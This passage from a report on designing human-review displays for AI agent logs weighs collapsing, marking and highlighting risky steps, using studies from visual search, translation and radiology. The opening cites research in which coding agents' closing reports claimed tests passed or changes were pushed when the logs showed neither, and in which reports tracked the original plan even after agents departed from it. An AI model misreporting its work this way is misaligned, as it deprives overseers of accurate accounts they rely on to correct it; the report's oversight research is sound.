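A summary can mislead in ways that a collapsed step can't, especially if the agent writes it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 1% of the 400-action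 log.

The false claims are more worrying than the omissions, since any report has to be shorter than the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository but had not done so. A language model did much of the matching, and a check by hand found that it credited the agents with too much, so the reports may have covered even less than 9.4%.

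Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it, with a correlation of 0.55. This is a problem because supervisors most need to know about the departures. But the researchers compared only sequences of broad action types, such as reading and writing, so the result doesn't show that agents conceal particular actions. An agent that has misunderstood its task, like the one at PocketOS, would presumably also repeat the misunderstanding in its report. An operator can avoid that problem by having a separate program write the summary from the recorded commands, though that program can still omit something important.

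Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested what people notice when an agent's work is summarized in different ways. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and lists each action under steps that users can collapse into short summaries. In the first study, people asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

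In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three designs, and could also consult the original log. They caught wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest that the design mattered too, since many accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

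In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist beside the full log and linked each item to the lines behind it. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. They judged 77% of all answers correctly, compared with 73%, but with only 12 people that difference is too small to mean much. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The checklist was based on the agent's own account, so it could show a green tick next to a requirement the agent reported meeting but had not met.

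The people in the second study liked the ordinary display least on average, but those who also ranked the designs for checking an answer ranked it first by a narrow margin. A summary seems to work best as an index to the log. It should not replace the log, and each statement in it should link to the command that supports it. If a summary includes a claim that the tests passed but no command supports it, the display can show that too.

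### When collapsing pays

Whether collapsing helps depends on how good the risk scores are and how much time the reviewer has. Let *M* be the system's marker recall. Suppose that a mark guarantees a look, that nobody opens the collapsed steps and that a reviewer who looks at an anomaly objects with probability *q* on either display. The collapsed log then catches a share *M* × *q* of the anomalies and the plain log catches *g* × *q*, where *g* is again the chance of a look without help. Collapsing helps only if

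M > g.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 59% of the risky steps in HINTBench. With that as *M*, collapsing helps a reviewer who has one minute for the 400-action log, since their chance of looking at an average line is only about 45%. It harms a reviewer who has five minutes and a 95% chance. If reviewers also look at a share *f* of the anomalies that the display has reduced, the condition becomes

M + (1 − M) × f > g.

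For the five-minute reviewer, *f* would have to be above 0.88. Small type might meet that threshold, but a collapsed group of steps probably would not.

This comparison slightly understates the benefit of collapsing, because looking at an action is not the same as understanding it. Five minutes for 400 actions allows about three fixations per action. The same time spent on 20 marked actions allows 60 fixations each, so *q* should rise. If *q* doubled, *M* would only have to exceed half of *g*, or 0.475, and a marker recall of 59% would be enough even if nobody opened a collapsed step. No one has measured how much *q* rises with reading time on an agent log, so the operator needs to measure this before collapsing much of the display.

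Until then, a cautious operator could put low-risk actions in small type and collapse only bulky results, such as the forty red lines of a failed test, under a one-line notice of the failure. Commands that can't be undone should stay at full size whatever their risk score. They would take up little space, because only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed matched their patterns for irreversible commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes. At that rate, the 400-action log would contain about one such command. The operator can collapse more when reviewers have little time, or once repeated random checks of the collapsed parts have found nothing.

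## Choosing how to mark the risky parts

A full-size command among smaller lines is easier to find, but it may still look like ordinary text. The display needs a mark to draw the reviewer's eyes to action 287. Designers can choose from several kinds of mark, and the evidence about them is uneven.

| Form of mark | What the reviewer learns from it | What experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured highlight | Which words to check | Translators fixed more planted errors, but people checking AI answers accepted more wrong ones |
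| Box | Where there is something to check | Searchers missed fewer faint letters when a box surrounded every letter |
| Arrow | Which way to look | No clear effect in a cockpit simulation that combined arrows with highlights |
| Graded shading | How serious the problem might be | Translators worked with two grades, but no group had a single grade for comparison |
| Subtle flicker | Only that something drew their eyes | There seems to be no test of it on agent logs |

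Subtle flicker briefly pulses a line's brightness and stops before the reviewer's eyes arrive. Peripheral vision notices change well, so the flicker can draw the eye, and the line looks normal while the reviewer reads it. This is a drawback for oversight, because a reviewer who arrives at action 287 and finds an ordinary line has no reason to read it with more suspicion than the line before. If they look away, no mark remains to bring them back.

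### Dots, moving squares and boxes

*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) tested three ways of directing people's search without hinting at where the target is. Participants searched online for a T among Ls on a mottled background. Half of the displays contained a T, and some of the Ts were close to the background in brightness. Each experiment had about 20 participants, who saw every display twice, the second time with or without a cue.

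- **Random cueing.** A yellow dot jumped to a new random place every half second. People missed as many Ts as before.
- **Area cueing.** A yellow square, a third as tall as the screen, moved in a spiral from the centre outwards, and people had instructions to follow it. They searched longer when there was no T, but didn't miss fewer.
- **Item cueing.** A yellow box surrounded every letter. People missed fewer Ts but took longer. Relative to displays without boxes, searches slowed by about 0.4 seconds when there was a T and 1.2 seconds when there was none.

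Showing each display twice also let the researchers separate random misses from reliable ones, where the same person would overlook the same target every time. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of targets that people miss on the first and second showing, and P₁₂ the share they miss both times. If all misses are random, P₁₂ equals P₁ × P₂. Otherwise, the share of targets that people would always miss is

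d = (P₁₂ − P₁ × P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

Suppose a reviewer reads a set of logs twice, missing 20% of the anomalies each time and 10% both times. If the misses were independent, the reviewer would miss only 4% both times. The formula gives *d* = 0.06 / 0.70, so this reviewer would overlook about 9% of the anomalies however often they reread the logs. The boxes mainly reduced these reliable misses, which were more common with faint letters, and had no significant effect on random misses. A line like action 287, which looks just like its neighbours, is probably comparable to a faint letter.

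Li and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to show searchers where they had already looked did not reduce misses. This is discouraging for an operator who wants to track a reviewer's gaze and shade the unread lines.

In a second paper, *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) repeated the test in a laboratory with an eye tracker to find out why the boxes worked. They ran two experiments with 20 students each. The boxes again reduced misses, but only for the faintest Ts. The boxes could have helped by drawing people's eyes to letters they would otherwise have skipped, or by making letters easier to recognise once people looked.

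The eye movements mostly supported the explanation that boxes helped by directing people's gaze. Without boxes, people who missed a T had usually not looked close to it. With boxes, their eyes came much closer to the faint Ts they still missed, so most of the remaining misses were failures to recognize the T. People also looked at each spot for less time with boxes, which may mean that recognition improved a little too. Boxes didn't help people find the more visible Ts, and in one of the two experiments they slowed those searches.

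A box around action 287 should therefore prevent a search miss, but a recognition miss might take its place. Looking near a target is often not enough even in a simple search. Li and colleagues cite a finding that when people's eyes landed very close to a target, their next eye movement went to it only about half the time.

These boxes surrounded every letter, so the target was always marked, regardless of any risk score. An operator could copy this by boxing every command that changes something outside the agent and leaving file reads and test output without boxes. Action 287 would then get a box whatever its score. If the 400-action log contained 60 such commands, a five-minute review would allow five seconds for each. The operator could also add stronger marks to the actions with the highest risk scores. The comparison with letters is loose because a T always has the same shape and appeared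 on half of the displays, while anomalies are rare and have no particular shape.

### Marks that follow the reviewer's eyes

A live display could track the reviewer's gaze and mark only what they are neglecting. *Measuring user response to attention guidance* (Wilkins, Durant and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ICUa (Integrated Cognitive User assistance), a program built around a simulated cockpit. Participants had three jobs at once: resetting warning lights and scales, keeping a drifting target centred, and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. If a job had needed attention for two seconds and the participant wasn't looking at it, the program drew a red highlight around it and put a small red arrow where the participant was looking, pointing to the job. The program marked one job at a time and removed the highlight and arrow as soon as the participant looked at it.

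The guidance had no clear effect. The researchers could compare 13 people's performance on the difficult version of the task with and without it. Counting failures of up to ten seconds, they found that the jobs spent an average of 72 seconds in a failed state without guidance and 67 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. People also divided their gaze between the jobs in the same way with or without guidance. Looking at a job would have removed the guidance towards it, yet guidance towards the lights and scales stayed on the screen for 3.4 seconds on average and for as long as 17. Participants evidently often ignored an arrow right where they were looking.

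Wilkins and colleagues suggest that simple visual guidance may not be enough under a heavy workload, and that cues should relate more directly to what the person is doing. The task may also have limited the benefit of guidance. In the difficult version without guidance, at least one job was in a failed state 67% of the time, so a red highlight would have added little information. About half of all failures ended before the two-second wait was over, so guidance could not have shortened them. With only 13 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit, and it can't separate the effects of highlights and arrows because it always showed them together.

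This result matters more for a person supervising several live agents than for someone reading a finished log, who has no other task to attend to. The supervisor may ignore even a conspicuous mark while dealing with another agent. Making an agent wait for the supervisor's answer before it runs a dangerous command is safer than relying on the supervisor to notice a mark in time.

The program showed one highlight at a time to avoid what *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, an earlier design paper by Durant, Wilkins and colleagues, calls "misplaced saliency", in which several alerts at once overload people because they have to decide which one to deal with first. The same concern applies to logs. The paper tested the program only on simulated users. One always went straight to a new highlight, even in the middle of a job, while another finished its current job first. Neither did better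 on every task. A reviewer in the middle of a difficult command may likewise be better off finishing it before a new mark appears, if the other agent can wait.

Ohneiser, Szöllősi and Balló (2019) built a system for air traffic controllers that starts with a mild cue and strengthens it in steps if the controller doesn't pay attention. They tested it with five people. Durant and colleagues report that users felt their workload ease somewhat, but that the trial did not clearly compare performance with and without the system. Gradual escalation suits problems that develop over minutes, but a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves little time for a mild first cue.

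### Highlights in the work of translators

Correcting machine translations is quite similar to reviewing an agent's log. Translators read a lot of machine-made text, most of it acceptable, and have to find the parts that are wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar et al., 2025) studied 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six first corrected the texts without highlights, to show which words professionals would change. Another 24 corrected the same texts in the main task, and the remaining 12 judged the quality of the results.

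The main task covered about 6,800 words of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Each translator worked with one of four displays, so there were three translators per display in each language:

- **No highlights.**
- **Best-case highlights**, which marked the words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed. The paper calls these *oracle* highlights.
- **Trained highlights**, from a model that had learned from errors marked by people.
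- **Uncertainty highlights**, which marked the words that the translation model itself was unsure about.

Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 critical errors, for example by dropping a "not" or swapping two numbers. Translators edited 44% of these errors without highlights, 60% with either kind of automatic highlight, and 63% with the best-case highlights.

Marking more errors did not lead professional translators to fix more of them. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages and the trained highlights covered 62%, but translators edited 60% of the errors in both cases. If they looked at the highlighted words, as seems likely, the about 40% of errors they left alone under the uncertainty highlights were recognition or decision misses.

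Most of the translators thought the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". People are poor judges of where they have looked, and they can also misjudge what helped them. An operator who chose a display by asking reviewers whether they liked the marks might remove marks that work. But some complaints were fair. The highlights often marked words that were fine, and some translators said they found errors that weren't highlighted, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

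The effect on speed depended on the text. On biomedical abstracts, about two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them than they later did without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, the same share worked faster with highlights, some up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may need to look up a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post. A marked command in a log is probably more like the medical term, because the reviewer has to find out what the volume contains before deciding. Adding marks may therefore increase review time.

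### Whether translators neglected the text without highlights

If highlights draw effort away from everything else, translators should edit less outside them. The paper doesn't report this rate for all texts together, but it follows from two numbers that the paper does report. One is the share of highlighted characters that translators edited. The other, written Λ, is that share divided by the share they edited outside the highlights. So

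edit rate outside = edit rate inside / Λ.

For comparison, the researchers laid the best-case highlights over the work of translators who had never seen them.

| | Inside, highlights shown | Inside, not shown | Outside, highlights shown | Outside, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 / 4.33 = 0.06 | 0.28 / 2.55 = 0.11 |
| Italian | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.37 / 4.62 = 0.08 | 0.18 / 6.00 = 0.03 |

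Translators into Dutch edited the highlighted words about as much as they would have without highlights, but edited the other words only about half as much, as would be expected if the highlights made them neglect the rest. Translators into Italian edited more both inside and outside the highlights. Sarti and colleagues think cultural factors may explain part of the difference between the languages.

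Even the Dutch result doesn't prove that translators missed errors. Many edits replace an acceptable phrase with one the translator prefers, so a translator who makes fewer edits may only be skipping unnecessary ones. The groups were also tiny. Of the three people who translated into Dutch without highlights, one edited 32% of the characters in the social media posts and another edited 7%, so one person who edits heavily could have produced much of the gap.

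The errors that remained after editing are better evidence. Other translators counted them in a random sample of 148 passages. These are the averages per translator, with minor and major errors added together:

| | Errors left, Dutch | Errors left, Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 134 | 150 |
| No highlights | 101 | 98 |
| Best-case highlights | 120 | 44 |
| Trained highlights | 134 | 99 |
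| Uncertainty highlights | 84 | 119 |

In Dutch, all three kinds of highlights reduced edits outside the marks. With uncertainty highlights, for example, the rate was 0.08, compared with 0.12 for translators who hadn't seen them. Fewer edits outside the marks did not consistently go with more remaining errors. The groups with best-case and trained highlights left more errors than the group without highlights, but the group with uncertainty highlights left fewer. These counts cover whole passages, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors were outside the highlights.

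The trained highlights missed three of the 13 planted errors in both languages. Without highlights, translators edited 100%, 17% and 0% of the copies of these three errors. With the trained highlights, they edited 50%, 33% and 25%. The average hardly changed, from 39% to 36%, but half of the translators missed one error that everyone had caught without highlights. Three errors are too few to tell whether translators neglected unmarked text or the differences were due to chance.

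Translators may also be less likely than reviewers to neglect what isn't marked. A translator reads every sentence because each one has to be translated well, but a reviewer with five minutes for 400 actions may use the marks to decide which actions to read.

### Highlights that make an answer look right

Marks can also point to evidence supporting a piece of text. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the places in their answers that used those facts. The researchers then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were right.

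| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |

The highlights made students faster and more trusting. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 28% to 45%. If we apply the signal detection formulas to these averages, with a wrong answer as the target, the criterion rises from about 0.11 to 0.45 and sensitivity falls from about 1.39 to 1.14. This means students needed more evidence to reject an answer and became somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

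Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than not. By the figures above, this holds when more than about 75% of the answers are right. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. If 99 answers in 100 are right, highlights raise accuracy from about 79% to 84%, but they also raise the chance of missing the one wrong answer, which in a log could be action 287, from 28% to 45%.

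Risk marks point instead to what may be wrong, so this experiment doesn't show that they would make reviewers more trusting. But it is a strong reason to avoid marking what seems right. A green tick or a "verified" label on an agent's action could easily have the same effect as the highlighted facts, especially if the agent supplies the evidence for it.

### How many marks to show

Each added mark leaves the reviewer less time for the others. In QE4PE, the share of text highlighted was one of the main factors that lengthened editing. QE4PE used documents in which highlights covered at most 30% of the words. Marking 30% of the 400-action log would produce 120 marks, and a reviewer with five minutes could give each one 2.5 seconds, or about ten fixations.

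The operator has to balance this against marker recall. Marker recall *M* depends on the number of marks *N*, and the chance *q* that a reviewer objects to a marked anomaly depends on how many seconds they spend on it. If the reviewer divides *T* seconds equally between the marks and reads nothing else, the share of anomalies they catch is

M(N) × q(T / N).

With more marks, *M* rises and *q* falls. Here is an example with invented values and a five-minute review:

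| Marks | Seconds per mark | M | q | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Twenty marks work best here, even though forty would cover more of the anomalies. An operator can estimate *M* by running the risk scorer on logs with known anomalies, and *q* by timing reviewers on marked logs. The formula doesn't account for the fact that when there are many marks, most of them will be false. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop taking the marks seriously, as some of the translators did.

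An older translation study, *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023), shows the same trade-off within sentences. Its program marks where a translation differs in meaning from the original. It deletes a matching pair of phrases from the two texts and checks whether a model rates what remains as closer in meaning. It highlights the pair whose removal raises that rating most, with a bonus for short phrases, and repeats this until no removal raises the rating further or the model rates the texts as equivalent.

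Without the bonus, the highlights covered 54% of the English text and included 76% of the words that people had marked as different. With it, they covered 37% and included 61%. The share of highlighted words that people had also marked rose only from 52% to 58%. The shorter highlights left out a good deal that mattered, but Briakou and colleagues still preferred them, partly because people had marked only about 40% of the text. An operator reading a log might reasonably accept longer highlights, as long as there are few of them, because missing a command can be much worse than missing a nuance.

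### Whether to grade the marks

Grades show a reviewer who doesn't have time to check every mark where to start. Sarti and colleagues used two grades partly because earlier studies had found that users prefer more informative highlights. Preference is weak evidence, though, because the translators badly misjudged how the highlights affected their own work.

Continuous shading, from pale to dark, makes the palest marks easy to miss. Searchers reliably overlook faint targets, and a reviewer who is concentrating on another command needs much more contrast to see them. Fine shades also make the risk scores look more precise than they are. Two grades of mark that are both easy to see avoid most of these problems. One could be for commands that can't be undone, which a simple rule can often recognise, and the other for everything else above the risk threshold.

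The design also calls for stronger marks on lines that reviewers tend to overlook. This can conflict with grading, because reviewers will probably take a stronger mark to mean greater danger. The operator can avoid the conflict by using colour only for seriousness and adding a box to lines that are easy to overlook. Neither colour should already appear in the log, since a red mark stands out much less next to forty red lines from a failed test.

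### Whether to give a reason

When a mark comes with no explanation, the reviewer has to work out what is wrong, and even professionals often failed to do that with the planted errors. Sarti and colleagues propose adding suggested corrections to future highlights to justify each mark. The highlights of Briakou and colleagues already give a kind of reason, because they show the two phrases whose meanings differ. In two user studies, these paired highlights helped people find subtle differences in meaning and critical translation errors. The studies were small, and the improvement for subtle differences was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.1).

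The same method would suit agent logs, where an action is often wrong only in relation to something else. The display could mark action 287 together with the words of the request it may exceed. In the earlier example of a volume relabelled "temporary", it could show the relabelling and the deletion side by side.

A written reason should give facts that the reviewer can check and, like a summary, should come from the recorded commands. A reviewer can read "Deletes volume prod-data. The request mentions only test files. No backup in this log" in a few seconds and know what to verify. "Probably routine cleanup" would give them a reason not to check, and if it were wrong, they would probably still approve the deletion.

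## What reviewers miss when the marks are wrong

A mark can help only with an action the risk scorer picks out, and in HINTBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 59% of the risky steps. Suppose the display marks ten of the 400 actions and action 287 isn't among them. The reviewer checks the ten, finds nothing wrong and has to decide how carefully to read the other 390. Many people would probably stop sooner than they would have on a plain log and miss what they hadn't yet examined, which psychologists call *early quitting*.

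### How marks cut a search short

Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where *computer-aided detection* (CAD) programs mark suspicious spots on medical images. A 2011 study suggested that CAD might not improve results in clinics, even though extra information ought to improve a search. This was one of the findings that led the psychologist Trafton Drew to study CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*.

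Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they searched for a target. A red circle sometimes surrounded the target and sometimes something else. According to Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, people looked at less of the display when it had circles, and missed more targets when a circle was in the wrong place. But their search times weren't clearly shorter, and some displays had several circles, so the experiment couldn't show whether people had quit early.

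Moher and colleagues designed a cleaner test and analysed the results of 163 people. Each display had 12 letters behind grey noise that imitated breast tissue, and a third of the displays had a T among the Ls. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other, which gives a marker recall of 0.75 or 0.25. Nobody told the participants which kind of marks they had.

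| | No marks | Marker recall 0.75 | Marker recall 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle was on another letter | – | 42% | 62% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Average time before correctly reporting no T, with a circle on the display | 4.4 s (no circle) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

Reliable marks helped overall, but when they were on the wrong letter, people found 42% of the Ts, compared with 63% for people who had no marks. All groups saw the same images, so harder displays can't explain the gap. Unreliable marks didn't cause this drop, even though people still checked the circled letter early.

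People with reliable marks quit early on displays without a T. They gave up after 3.3 seconds when there was a circle and 3.5 seconds when there wasn't, while people without marks took 4.4 seconds. Most of the difference therefore came from a general habit of searching for less time, and only a little came from reacting to the circle. A reviewer who has come to rely on marks may likewise hurry through a screen of the log that has none.

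Quitting early was partly reasonable. Of the 300 displays shown to the group with reliable marks, 25 had a T but a circle on another letter, and 100 had a circle but no T. Once people saw that the circled letter was an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 25/125, or 20%. For the group with unreliable marks, it was 75/175, or 43%. People estimated 23% and 37%, so they had roughly noticed the difference. A searcher who gains little by going on may sensibly stop, but a reviewer who stops could miss a deleted database, which matters much more than saving a second of reading time.

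The experiment also suggests that frequent false marks don't stop people from quitting early. Even in the reliable group, 125 of the 200 circles falsely marked Ls. People kept trusting the circles anyway, presumably because they caught most of the Ts. Most marks in an agent log will be false too, since anomalies are so rare.

The participants were mostly online volunteers with nothing at stake. Every display with a T also had a circle somewhere, so the experiment can't show what happens when an anomaly is on a screen with no marks. Ts were also much more common than anomalies are in a log, although Moher and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which targets appeared on only 2% of trials and marks had similar effects.

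### Whether experts do the same

Experienced radiologists' detection rates can fall even more than the volunteers' did. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge et al., 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with marks from a commercial AI system. Half of the readers had at least 14 years of experience. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them.

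The readers' gaze changed much less than their answers. On these cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. They may have looked at many of the cancers and decided that an unmarked spot was probably harmless. This would be a decision miss rather than early quitting, and making the reviewer look at every line wouldn't prevent it. But fixation rate doesn't show where people looked, so this is only a plausible reading. The readers also always worked without AI first, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

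Reviewers can become more accurate while searching a smaller area. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI system. According to the summary in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate when they used AI.

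Matsumoto and colleagues found that correct marks can widen a search instead of narrowing it. Three radiologists searched 180 chest X-rays for nodules and similar growths, first with boxes drawn on some of the images and then, at least two weeks later, without boxes. When a box was on the nodule, the radiologists covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes.

But 24 of the 120 nodules had no box, and on half of those X-rays a box surrounded something harmless instead. The number that each radiologist found follows from the accuracy figures in the paper:

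| | Unboxed nodules found, boxes off | Unboxed nodules found, boxes on | All nodules found, boxes off | All nodules found, boxes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 81 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Radiologist 2 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 95 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 72 of 120 | 95 of 120 |

The boxes hardly changed the second radiologist's total, but they changed which nodules this radiologist found. With the boxes on, the radiologist's answers matched them on 95% of the X-rays, so the human reading added almost nothing to the program's. This radiologist was also the fastest, typically taking about 5 seconds per X-ray with a correct box, while the others took 13 to 15. Three radiologists are too few to show how common such readers are. Still, an operator who looked only at the total would see a slight improvement and miss that this reviewer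 no longer provided independent oversight.

### When marks do more harm than good

The earlier formula for the gain from a mark counted only the marked action. The full calculation has to subtract what the mark costs elsewhere. Let *M* again be marker recall, and suppose reviewers trust the marks as much as the reliable group in Moher's experiment did. They find 89% of the marked anomalies and 42% of the unmarked ones, so marks help only if

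0.89 × M + 0.42 × (1 − M) > 0.63.

This requires *M* to be above 0.21/0.47, or about 0.45. The 59% from HINTBench clears that threshold, but not by much.

The inequality treats all anomalies as equally harmful. Suppose instead that an unmarked anomaly does *k* times as much damage as a marked one. The marks gain 0.89 − 0.63 = 0.26 on each marked anomaly and lose 0.63 − 0.42 = 0.21 on each unmarked one, so they do net harm if

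k > (0.26 / 0.21) × M / (1 − M).

The limit is about 3.7 at *M* = 0.75 but only 1.8 at *M* = 0.59. If the risk scores are good, *k* should be well below 1, because the scorer marks the actions that could do the most damage. But *k* can be large if the scorer underestimates some kinds of harm, as it did with the disabled test in the earlier example. One such error could do more harm than several marks prevent.

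Marker recall also depends on the kind of failure. The next table applies the same calculation to Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on HINTBench. The last column uses the rates for the participants in Moher's study who had unreliable marks. They found 84% of marked targets and 62% of unmarked ones.

| Kind of failure | Marker recall | Found by reviewers who trust the marks | Found by reviewers who distrust them |
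|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.36 | 59% | 70% |
| Procedural | 0.51 | 66% | 73% |
| Capability | 0.62 | 71% | 76% |
| State | 0.69 | 74% | 77% |
| Goal | 0.75 | 77% | 79% |

Without marks, the figure would be 63% in every row. Trusted marks would therefore make reviewers worse at catching factual failures and only slightly better at catching procedural ones, which would include action 287. The percentages come from tests with letters on a noisy background and shouldn't guide staffing. The comparison between rows is more useful because it shows that marks can help on average and still make reviewers worse at catching one kind of failure.

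Distrustful reviewers do better in every row. By these figures, trust becomes the better policy only when marker recall exceeds 0.8. The true threshold may be higher, because the difference between 89% and 84% could be chance. If it is, distrustful reviewers find more at any marker recall below 1. However, the distrustful group searched 37% longer than the trusting group on displays with a circle but no T, and a reviewer with five minutes for 400 actions may not have that time.

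An operator would like reviewers to start with the marks and then search the rest as if there were none, but warnings seem to achieve this only partly. *The message matters* (2024) cites a finding that people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the marking program was less accurate. Moher and colleagues cite an experiment in which people told to ignore the marks entirely missed fewer targets when the marks were wrong, but still relied on them somewhat. The radiologists in Matsumoto's study knew that the boxes had a sensitivity of 80%, but one of them followed the boxes almost completely.

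Training doesn't guarantee protection against wrong suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

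### When a trusted marker meets a new kind of failure

Moher's participants stopped searching early only when they had learned to trust the marks. A good marker that can't detect a new kind of failure is therefore more dangerous than a bad marker, because reviewers keep the trust they formed on the old kinds.

Suppose marker recall has been 0.75 for months, and the company then connects the agent to a new cloud service. The risk scorer knows few of the service's commands and marks only 10% of the anomalies there. Reviewers who still trust the marks would find

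0.89 × 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.90 = 0.47

of these anomalies, compared with 0.63 on a plain log. If a tenth of all anomalies involve the new service, overall marker recall falls only from 0.75 to about 0.69. Reviewers would still find about 74% of all anomalies, so the operator's averages would make the display look like a success.

Such gaps are likely. TrajAD's detector, for example, was much worse at locating faulty steps on a kind of task left out of its training. In radiology, the same problem arises when equipment differs. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compares results for 22,673 women screened on machines from three manufacturers.

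Reviewers get little information that would correct their trust in the marks. They notice a false mark because they check it and find nothing wrong. They learn of a missing mark only if they find the anomaly themselves or the damage shows up later. Moher's participants had 50 practice displays with feedback after each answer, which probably helped them learn how reliable the marks were. A reviewer who overlooks most of the unmarked anomalies gets no such feedback and will probably overestimate the marker.

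Sánchez describes how long such a weakness can last. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and couldn't judge how the program performed across a whole hospital. A reviewer who reads one log at a time is in much the same position.

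### False marks and deference

A mark can also point at something harmless, and the reviewer may then see a problem that isn't there. This is a form of automation bias. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans. Half of the scans had at least one false AI mark for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The radiologists read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. When they used the AI, they were told to look at its marks before the plain images.

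The three least experienced radiologists gave 30 ratings of falsely marked spots. They were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of these without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced group and stayed at 19 for the very experienced one. The least experienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false findings with the AI, compared with 9 without it.

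The same marks raised the radiologists' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100% and helped them read faster. But the study mainly tested false marks, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how they would do on aneurysms that the AI fails to mark. Many of the radiologists weren't worried about such misses because they assumed that a commercial product would miss very little. That kind of trust leads reviewers to stop searching too early.

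Some radiologists went along with the marks because of legal risk rather than perception. Two of them told the researchers that they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. Agent reviewers could face similar pressure. If something goes wrong after a reviewer approves a marked action, and the log records both the mark and the approval, the reviewer will look careless. The reviewer's safest choice is then to block marked actions and approve unmarked ones, which may not be the safest choice for the company.

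Experience protected people less in another experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
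|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

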